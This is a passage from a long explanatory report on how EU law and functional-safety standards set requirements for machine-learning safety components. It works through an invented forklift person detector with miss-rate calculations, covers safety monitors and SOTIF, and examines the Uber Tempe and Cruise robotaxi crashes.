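**The driverless car** comes under Section B because the EU's vehicle approval laws have been listed there since 2024. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it has to take the high-risk requirements into account, but the Act sets no deadline for this.

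**The powered knee** comes under Section A, as a medical device. Its controller has to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028, but only if the knee needs a third-party assessment. Devices in the lowest risk class usually don't need assessment by a notified body, and many artificial limbs have been in that class. A knee controller could therefore be a safety component, and could make its wearer fall down the stairs, without being high-risk under the Act. Even if the controller is high-risk, a knee model already on sale before the deadline can stay on sale until its maker significantly changes the design.

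**The forklift** is covered by the Machinery Regulation, which lawmakers moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by lawmakers. These acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. The deadline and the required level of protection make this a firmer commitment than the one for cars.

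Robots that work near people in factories and warehouses are machinery too. The case of surgical robots is less clear, and Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) raises the question of whether the exemption extends to them. The medical device laws are still in Section A, so a surgical robot sold as a medical device would seem to stay under that section.

### The Machinery Regulation's own definition

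The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces a directive from 2006. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out that it still applies from 20 January 2027, although other parts of the timetable have slipped. Forklift makers therefore have to follow it for about a year and a half before the new AI requirements are due.

It has a narrower definition of a safety component. The part may be physical or digital, including software, but it must meet all of these conditions:

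- Its designer means it to fulfil a safety function.
- Someone sells it separately from the machine.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

A camera kit that a warehouse buys and bolts onto an old forklift could meet all four conditions. The same camera built in at the factory fails the second condition because it is not a separate product, but it is still a safety component under the AI Act. The Commission's draft uses only the AI Act's definition to decide what is high-risk.

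The Machinery Regulation matters for the third-party condition because it lists six categories of product that always need assessment by a notified body. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. For a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system.

It is unclear how much "self-evolving" covers. Most makers would train a forklift's person detector before sale and then freeze it. If the phrase covers any software whose behaviour came from training, the frozen detector needs assessment by a notified body and is high-risk. If it covers only software that keeps learning in the warehouse, a forklift with built-in braking may need no third-party assessment, and its braking would not be high-risk. The answer could affect more machines than anything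 in the new definition of a safety component.

The regulation also sets its own requirements for self-evolving or autonomous control systems. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, people must be able to correct the machine at any time, and the system must record data about its safety decisions. Makers keep that data for a year so that national authorities can request it. The data would not automatically help the driver or the safety representative in Ståhl and Romani's example, who want to know why the brakes never engaged.

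### The unions' objection and the industry's case

Moving only machinery to Section B was a compromise. The European Parliament had proposed moving every product law there, but a paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, recorded in April that none of them supported the idea.

The unions object that the AI Act had requirements written for AI and the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, told the Commission in May that it was a mistake to assume that existing product safety law alone could handle AI's risks. The ETUC argues that the move was also unnecessary, because the Act already let companies combine its paperwork with that of other product laws. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement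 but cannot create one.

Machinery makers reply that they faced two sets of rules for the same machine. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, an association of machinery manufacturers, says machine safety "is already strictly regulated", including where AI is involved. He argues that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of industrial AI, and that it needed to suit small and medium-sized companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm. This estimate comes from a trade association that wanted the change, so it is best read as an upper limit.

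Both sides overstate parts of their case. Ståhl and Romani write that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to safety components in machinery, but those obligations had not yet started. The same regulation postponed them to August 2028 for medical devices and other products, and the same date would have applied to a forklift if machinery had stayed in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment", but the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's existing assessment. Manufacturers therefore faced overlapping requirements but not necessarily two separate assessments.

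The unions have a better argument about what happens if the Commission is late. The knee would still come under the AI Act in August 2028, because the Act's requirements are already law. The forklift would have no new AI requirements until the delegated acts arrived, and Parliament or the Council could also block those acts. Past delays make another quite likely. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, so most of the standards meant to fill the gap did not yet exist.

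VDMA is right that the Machinery Regulation already covers AI to some extent, for example in its rules on self-evolving systems. But it sets no quality criteria for training data, which is a serious omission for machines that have to recognise people. The delegated acts could fix this.

The union federation industriAll Europe also warned, in a letter to Parliament's lead negotiator, that a narrower definition could lead to "de facto deregulation" of systems that affect workers' safety. Ståhl and Romani give AI-supported braking as an example of what further narrowing could exclude. The final text does not exclude it, since braking to avoid hitting people serves a safety purpose and is dangerous if it fails.

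VDMA had also asked lawmakers to leave out danger to property and to add the Machinery Regulation's condition that the product can work without the part. That condition helps to separate protective add-ons from ordinary spare parts in machinery law, but in the AI Act it could have excluded a robotaxi's driving software from the definition, because the car cannot drive without it. Lawmakers were wise to leave the condition out, although VDMA had placed it at the end of a long sentence, where it might have limited only the alternative based on purpose.

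A different objection, made in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, is that machinery law may address physical safety but was not designed for risks to fundamental rights, and that AI in machines can also affect the pace of work and how managers allocate tasks. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses still covers some of these risks, including those from certain systems that monitor or evaluate workers, but it would not necessarily cover a forklift that simply sets a pace its driver can't keep up with.

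The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until harmonised standards exist, machinery makers still have to assess risks using current technical standards and, to limit their liability, the state of science and technology. A forklift maker could sensibly start with the AI Act's rules on training data, because the delegated acts have to reflect them and a detector is much easier to retrain before the trucks are shipped.

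## Setting requirements for correct functioning

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems. Engineers who set requirements for it usually start from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from a machine. Other standards adapt it to particular industries, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC 61508 was written with hardware and hand-written code in mind, so it suits some parts of an AI system much better than others.

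### The procedure, step by step

The full procedure has 16 phases and runs through the machine's whole life. Six steps contain most of the decisions, and an invented forklift project shows what each involves:

1. **List the hazards.** The truck could drive into a pedestrian, drop its load or tip over on a bend. The team considers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
2. **Rate each one.** The team estimates how often the hazard would lead to harm, and how severe the harm would be, if nothing protected against it. An example table in the standard combines six grades of likelihood with four of severity. A hazard likely to kill somebody several times in the machine's lifetime is unacceptable in any circumstances.
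3. **Define a safety function.** For instance: "When a person is in the truck's path, brake in time to stop short of them, and stay stopped until the path is clear." The definition names the hazardous event and the safe state.
4. **Assign a safety integrity level.** The level, from 1 to 4, depends on the gap between the risk without the function and the tolerable risk. Each further factor of ten raises the level by one. If level 4 is not enough, the truck needs some other protection, such as a fence.
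5. **Build it.** Engineers choose parts with known failure rates, add backups, and write the software using methods that the standard recommends for that level.
6. **Verify it.** They check each stage of the work against the one before, then test the finished function. A later change to the design sends them back to whichever steps it affects.

To reduce risk, IEC 61508 puts safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, repeats this order and places safety functions in the second group, to be tried after safer design. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

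The integrity level applies to the whole function, from the camera to the brakes. A supplier who advertises "level 2 software" is using the term loosely, because software has no dangerous failure rate until someone connects it to a machine.

### What the four levels demand

| Level | Function needed once a year or less: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures |
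|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| **2** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| **3** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| **4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

People step in front of a forklift far more often than once a year, so the right-hand column applies to its braking. Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, which is too long to observe one truck, so engineers calculate the braking failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts.

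The calculation works for **random hardware failures**. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out or a solder joint will crack, but a large batch of identical relays fails at a fairly steady rate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the ISO 26262 definition, under which such errors "follow a probability distribution". Adding a second relay reduces the risk because the two are unlikely to wear out on the same day.

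A **systematic failure** has a definite cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Preventing it requires a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions, because an identical replacement part would fail in the same way. The shutdown of both Ariane 5 guidance computers was a systematic failure.

IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures mainly by requiring reviews, coding rules and tests, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A function's design quality, backups and calculated failure rate each limit the level it can reach, and the lowest limit applies, so excellent hardware cannot compensate for careless design. Civil aviation makes a similar division. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aircraft engineers apply failure probabilities to hardware, while the guidelines for software deliberately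 avoid them and prescribe a level of rigour in development.

### How often the forklift may miss someone

Suppose, again as an illustration, that two people an hour step into the truck's path. The target is one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the border between levels 1 and 2. Over a million hours, two million people will step in front of the truck, and the system may miss one of them:

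allowed chance of a miss = (1 failure ÷ 1,000,000 hours) ÷ (2 people per hour) = 1 in 2,000,000

In this warehouse, a detector that misses one person in a thousand would miss somebody every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the allowed rate. With a single daily shift, that is one miss about every three months.

The real limit would be tighter, because the permitted rate of dangerous failures must also cover faults in the cameras, computers and brakes. Braband and Schäbe propose in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an AI component should receive part of that rate, like any other component. If the detector received half, it could miss at most one person in four million.

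Many misses would injure nobody because the person would step aside or a driver would brake, which is a good reason to choose a lower integrity level in step 4. A team that has used this reason there cannot use it again to justify a higher miss rate.

Reducing the number of encounters may be cheaper than improving the detector. If a fenced walkway cut them from two an hour to one every ten hours, the same target would allow one miss in 100,000, so the walkway would improve safety as much as a detector with a twentieth of the misses. An error rate therefore means little without a demand rate. Someone wearing a powered knee may take thousands of steps a day, and a controller that misjudged one step in a thousand would make several errors a day.

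### Why ten camera frames are not ten chances

A forklift camera takes many pictures of the same person, but the miss rates for each frame can be multiplied together only if the misses are independent. If they were, a detector that misses a person in one frame out of ten would miss them in ten consecutive frames with a probability of one in ten billion, which would easily meet the target.

Multiplying the miss probabilities for each frame is valid only if each miss is independent of the others. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light. If the detector misses a worker because he is crouching behind a pallet, it will probably miss him in the next frame too.

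A simple model separates the two kinds of miss. Let c be the share of people whom the detector cannot recognise at all, and p the chance of a random miss in one frame for everyone else. Over n frames:

chance of missing a person completely = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If c is one in a thousand, p is one in ten and there are ten frames, the second term is almost zero and the result is still about one in a thousand. More frames would not help. The truck would be 2,000 times worse than the target, but a team that measured only the average miss rate per frame, about 10%, and assumed that misses in different frames were independent would conclude that it was more than 4,000 times better.

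In Pai's similar example, software checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for "no entry" signs so that it can warn the pilots. At the top taxiing speed of about 15 metres a second, with a 3-second reaction time and a requirement that signs be detectable at 85 metres, the system has just over a second to detect a sign. It collects 12 images in that time and confirms the sign only if enough of them contain a detection.

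The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight. Suppose that one detection in 12 images were enough to confirm a sign. If errors were independent between images, a model could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target. The independence assumption matters because conditions such as fog would affect all 12 images, so the same model could miss signs far more often than the target allows.

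Using several frames removes errors caused by brief disturbances, such as a flash of reflected light. To claim a further benefit, a team has to count each whole encounter with a person as one trial and measure misses per person rather than per frame.

### Whether a model's error rate belongs in the table

A trained model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic. IEC 61508 reserves its failure-rate calculations mainly for random failures. On a strict reading of the standard, engineers should not use a model's error rate in these calculations.

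The counterargument is that the inputs arrive by chance even though the model's answers do not. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes a network's error as a sum over all possible inputs:

G = Σ (1 if the network is wrong about x, otherwise 0) × (probability of meeting x)

The probabilities describe how often each input occurs in real use, so G is the chance that the network fails on a randomly chosen demand, as shown in the middle column of the table. Pai uses nearly the same formula and expects aviation regulators to require both a numerical target and rigorous development for learned components.

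The mathematics is sound, but G is hard to know because it depends on both the model and where it is used. A detector that meets the limit in one warehouse may exceed it in another where people wear hooded jackets. Braband and Schäbe point out that counting classification errors is not enough, because some matter more than others. For example, mistaking a person for a ladder is harmless if the forklift brakes for both.

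The amount of evidence needed is a bigger obstacle. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the detector misses fewer than one person in two million, the team would need six million encounters without a miss. At two encounters an hour, that takes three million hours, or 15 years for a hundred trucks that each work 2,000 hours a year. By the same rule, Pai's target needs only about 15,000 trials. It is much more lenient because the pilots are already looking for the signs themselves.

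Stored test images cannot easily fill the gap. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), subtitled "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", gives the example of a classifier that fails once in 100 million images but would still be unusable in a car that could accept only one failure in a billion.

IEC 61508 has an annex on statistical evidence for software that already exists. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) describes how, after enough successful use, a team might show that software built for level 1 also fits level 2. The annex is optional guidance, and successful use in one setting is weak evidence of how the software will perform in another.

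An error rate is most useful as a limit for ruling out models. The detector that misses one person in a thousand fails the forklift's target, however good its documentation is. A detector with no misses in 100,000 test encounters has passed a useful test, but the result only supports a claim of at most about one miss in 33,000 encounters, under conditions like those in the test.

### What a learned component breaks

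Several steps of the procedure assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and then trace each requirement to a piece of code. TR 5469 describes how trained models undermine this assumption.

A requirement such as "detect every person" is an incomplete specification. Standards for safety sensors offer a partial remedy by defining detection through measurements, such as how many pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. A forklift team could similarly require detection of a test dummy of a given height at given distances and light levels. This requirement would be testable, though it would still not cover every person.

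Protective measures in a trained model interfere with each other. If engineers add pictures of crouching workers to the training set, every part of the model may change, and it could become worse at detecting people who carry boxes. In ordinary software, engineers can give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it alone.

Code coverage is not a meaningful measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. For ordinary programs, IEC 61508 recommends tests that together run every statement and every branch, with the strictest methods at the highest safety integrity levels. A branch is a point where the program can take one of two paths, and an untested branch may hide an error. Neural networks typically have no such branches, so a single photograph can run almost all the code. A tester could report 100% coverage without showing the network a picture of a person. Coverage is still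 worth measuring for the ordinary software that loads the model and passes its output to the brakes.

After an ordinary repair, engineers trace which modules the change affects and retest those. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) argues that nobody can trace the effects of retraining a model in fine detail, so the whole system needs to be validated again. The six million encounters from before the retraining would no longer count in full, because a different model produced them.

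Even if the team never updates the detector, new uniforms or lamps in the warehouse can make it less accurate. The team therefore has to decide before the first sale who watches for such changes, what triggers retraining, and which tests a new version must pass before it is installed on the trucks.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 sorts AI by how a machine uses it and by how well existing safety methods suit the technology. The usage levels are easier to follow with examples, which here are invented:

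| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Part of the safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| **A2** | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A diagnostic tool that reports a worn brake sensor |
| **B1** | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates the braking rules |
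| **B2** | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| **C** | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often trucks meet pedestrians |
| **D** | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A label reader on a separate computer |

A technology's class depends on the available methods. Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand, can follow existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot follow them fully, but additional methods can fill the gaps. According to the report, no adequate set of methods was known for Class III. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

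At levels A to C, the report's table allows learning only during development. A detector that kept learning in the warehouse would fall outside the scheme unless engineers isolated it from the safety function.

One of the report's examples, a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse, resembles the forklift. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the image. Other software builds a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. The report assigns the network to level A1 and Class II. It lists questions about the network, such as how many training images are enough and what happens if the workplace differs from those images. It also gives kinds of evidence that could answer these questions.

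In the example, a team can reach Class II by finding methods for each desired property, but the report does not specify how well each method must work. That is reasonable for a technical report, which is meant to inform, but a manufacturer cannot demonstrate much by citing it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is supposed to supply actual requirements. It began as one document, which ISO/IEC had as a working draft in May 2024, and now has three parts:

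- **Part 1, requirements.** DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists it as a project that began in February 2025.
- **Part 2, guidance.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* sets out its scope, which includes the use of conventional safety functions to protect people from a system that uses AI.
- **Part 3, examples.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that voting on a committee draft, an intermediate stage before publication, closed on 11 April 2026.

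Carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance of AI in road vehicles. Its framework ranges from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for a safety argument, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. In June 2026, projects began on ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. A United Nations group on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems asked to extend its deadline for a reference document to June 2027, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

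China.org.cn reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that Chinese and American experts will jointly lead work on a new international standard for AI safety in vehicles. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said that automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard should divide this limit among AI subsystems and driving scenarios. The limit is ten times the failure rate that IEC 61508 allows at level 1, its least strict level. The two figures may not be comparable, because IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures and Li did not say what counts as a failure.

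### A simple monitor that can overrule the model

It is hard to prove that a detector meets the forklift's target, so designers often use a simpler system for the job. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a few lines of hand-written code apply the brakes if anything comes too close. The trained model can also send a braking request, but it cannot cancel the scanner's command.

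Morikawa and Matsubara explain that if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the model, the monitor takes over the integrity level and engineers can treat the model as unrelated to safety. Engineers then apply the ordinary procedure to a scanner and some short code, for which it works well. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a related safety architecture, which the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI-based controllers could safely run industrial robots.

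Making the monitor independent of the model takes some work. If they share a camera or a power supply, a dirty lens or a power cut will disable both. Even full independence may not be enough if neither part is good enough alone. If the model and the monitor each miss one person in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a million, which is still twice the forklift's limit.

The monitor also reduces productivity. A laser scanner does not distinguish a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both. TR 5469 warns that limits which are too simple can make a learned controller behave just like its limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. A common compromise is to keep the scanner's zone as short as the stopping distance allows. The model slows the truck early for people, and the scanner acts only as a last resort.

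The maker may then want to let the model switch the scanner off near pallets. This would make the model part of the safety function again, because a person it mistook for a pallet would lose both protections. The model would again have to meet the limit of one miss in two million.

A simple override is harder to use in other machines. In a powered knee, written code could cap the force and speed that a model may command, but it could not safely switch the motor off while the wearer is on stairs. A car can have separate emergency braking, but a false alarm at high speed may cause a rear-end crash. For such machines, TR 5469 describes monitors that account for how the machine moves and intervene while it can still reach a safe state. Monitors for robot arms also need to account for motion, because the arms take time to stop.

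Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more different models as backups for one another. They recommend giving the models different inputs, or different designs, training data and development teams. This may reduce shared errors, but a team would have to measure by how much.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some monitors use machine learning to judge when a detector is unreliable. A common type looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike the training data, because the detector's behaviour on them is largely untested. But an unfamiliar image doesn't always cause an error, and a detector can miss a person in an ordinary one.

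Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how much this matters in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They labelled each photograph in a public collection "unsafe" if YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed at least one person in it, and trained a monitor to predict that label. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two do not match. They used about 64,000 photographs for training and tuning, and a separate 2,693 for the main test.

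They set the monitor to allow a 5% rate of false alarms, and counted how many of the people in the accepted images the detector had found:

| | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar image types |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| **Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs** | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% | 29.8–32.8% |
| **New monitor** | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

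On ordinary photographs, the new monitor cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%, while the three detectors of unfamiliar inputs barely helped. The researchers measured how well each could separate safe from unsafe images, on a scale where 50% is chance. The new monitor scored 92.9%, and the three detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

The comparison favours the new monitor, because the researchers trained it on examples of the detector's failures and fitted the other three only to safe images. The new monitor still has a large lead over a fairer baseline, which also learned from labelled failures but used only DINO's signals and reached 69.1%.

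The monitor's performance fell sharply on six unfamiliar types of image: bad weather, cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos. On sketches and handmade objects, at least one older method did better. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that the monitor reaches 85% on both ordinary and novel images, but their results contradict this for the novel ones. On bad-weather images, which matter most for a vehicle, the monitor removed only about 16% of the misses.

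Even the best result is far from one miss in two million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the photographs include distant and half-hidden people who would be in no danger from a truck, and the test counted people in single images rather than whole encounters. Still, a monitor that leaves 15.5% of people undetected cannot perform a safety function, though it could reduce how often the truck relies on the laser scanner. The monitor also needs a second large model running alongside the detector. The researchers have not yet measured the delay this adds, during which the truck keeps moving and has less distance left to stop.

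Several types of monitor may catch what one type misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, and the model's response time and outputs. It also recommends looking for gradual shifts across many inputs, which no single image would reveal. In the warehouse, a slow rise in alarms after the company changed its uniforms would indicate such a shift. The review adds that a shift may require retraining the monitor as well as the model, and revising the safety case for both.

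## Setting requirements for harm that occurs without a fault

Better relays and backup brakes would not help the pedestrian hit by the forklift's crate, because the brakes work as specified. Cars that steer or brake based on camera images can also cause harm while working as specified. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so carmakers need a second set of requirements.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sets requirements for harm that occurs without a fault. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of shortcoming. The specification may leave something out, such as the loose crate, or the system may perform too poorly for the situation, like a detector that cannot recognise a crouching worker. ISO notes that such problems are especially relevant to machine learning.

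ISO concedes that these shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. A programmer can find a coding error by comparing the code with its specification, but finding a missing requirement means studying the places where the machine will operate and the people it will meet. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper, warns that perception software can fail to recognise an object and cause a hazard when all the hardware works, even if a fault analysis has rated the software "QM", the grade below all the car industry's safety integrity levels.

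The standard covers only road vehicles, but with few changes its method also suits forklifts. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, though the 2022 edition is still current.

### The method, step by step

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the activities in the standard. For the forklift they would look roughly like this:

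1. **Describe the function and its operating conditions.** The truck brakes for people in the aisles of one warehouse, at up to 11 kilometres an hour, on a dry floor with the lights on.
2. **List the hazardous behaviours.** The truck might fail to brake for a person, brake so hard that its load falls, or brake for no reason. The team drops a behaviour only if each hazard it could cause is harmless or generally controllable. The analysis also has to cover situations outside the operating conditions, such as a driver taking the truck into a rainy yard.
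3. **Set an acceptance criterion.** For each remaining behaviour, the team decides how much risk may remain.
4. **Find weaknesses and triggering conditions.** A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a weakness into hazardous behaviour. If the training data contain few crouching people, the trigger is a worker who crouches behind a pallet.
5. **Change the design if necessary.** The team can improve the sensors, restrict where or how fast the truck drives, hand control to a person, or make misuse harder. It then starts again from step 1.
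6. **Test the known situations**, first on separate parts and then on the whole truck.
7. **Search for unknown situations**, for instance through long trials in real warehouses.
8. **Decide on release and keep monitoring**, to check whether the estimate of the remaining risk was right.

These steps are based on sorting situations by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Redesign and restriction reduce the number of known hazardous situations. If the warehouse bans picking from floor level while trucks are running, fewer workers will crouch in the trucks' path. Testing turns unknown hazardous situations into known ones, which the team can then fix. The team can only estimate how many unknown ones remain, because nobody can give an example of one in advance.

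The standard's example of an acceptance criterion concerns emergency braking that activates for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. False braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the average distance between those collisions is

B = M ÷ A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. Suppose that vehicles in some country drive 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions. B is then 2 million kilometres.

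The standard treats false braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the true rate is exactly at the limit of one event per distance B, the chance of driving a distance d without any false braking is e^(−d/B). This falls to 5% when d is about three times B. A test fleet would therefore have to drive 6 million kilometres without any false braking to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

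The benchmark is strict in that most false braking does not cause a collision, but lenient in that it counts all rear-end collisions, including those the system could not have prevented. The same calculation for more automated cars gives test distances that Betschinske and colleagues consider infeasible.

### Misuse and the user who trusts too much

The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a car that still needs supervision steers itself. Another example is mode confusion, in which a driver believes a function is on when it is off. The standard excludes intentional alterations and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

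Foreseeable misuse can be hard to separate from deliberate alteration in practice. If a forklift keeps stopping and a worker tapes over its sensor, the worker has altered it on purpose, so a strict reading would exclude the case even if it was easy to foresee.

Inattention is harder to prevent because people tend to pay less attention as the machine improves. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less reliably when failures are rare. An instruction to stay alert is therefore weak protection. A testable requirement would have the machine monitor attention and respond to lapses, for example by sounding an alarm when the driver looks away for two seconds and slowing down after four. A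 forklift team that counts on the driver to brake has to allow for the same loss of attention.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with experimental driving software from Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB used its data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman:

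| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Standing still |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Standing still |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
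| **2.6** | Bicycle | Standing still |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| **1.5** | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| **0.2** | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected her early enough, but each new classification erased her earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was moving across the road. It instead predicted her path from what each type of object typically does, so a bicycle in a traffic lane was predicted to travel along the lane and an unknown object to stay where it was. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross outside a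 crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber had also limited the braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm alerted her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software chose a gradual slowdown, and the car was still doing 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) just before impact.

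The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent track test by Thatcham Research, the system also either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly.

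The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

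Uber knew about both the triggering condition and the misuse before the crash, but it had not turned either into an adequate requirement for the car. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to handle people crossing in the wrong place. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Yet about five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one.

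The missing requirement could read: "The car must brake for anyone in or approaching its path, anywhere on the road and however the software classifies them. If it cannot avoid a collision, it must reduce the impact speed as much as it can. It may rely on the operator only while it has evidence that the operator is watching." This covers functioning, because the software must keep tracking a person when their classification changes, and outcome, because reducing the impact speed limits the harm when tracking or prediction has already failed.

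Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, expect people to cross anywhere, and brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 miles an hour instead of 45. Its original worry may still have been justified at higher speeds.

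### San Francisco, October 2023

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The company commissioned a technical investigation from Exponent, an engineering firm, which Cruise (2024) released with a law firm's report on its dealings with regulators. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the reports' separate timelines. Measured from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian, the main events were:

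- **2.9 seconds before:** A human-driven Nissan hit her in the next lane. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but its planning did not consider that they might collide.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She landed in the robotaxi's lane. A braking command at this moment would still have avoided her.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The software ordered braking and steering because something occupied the space ahead.
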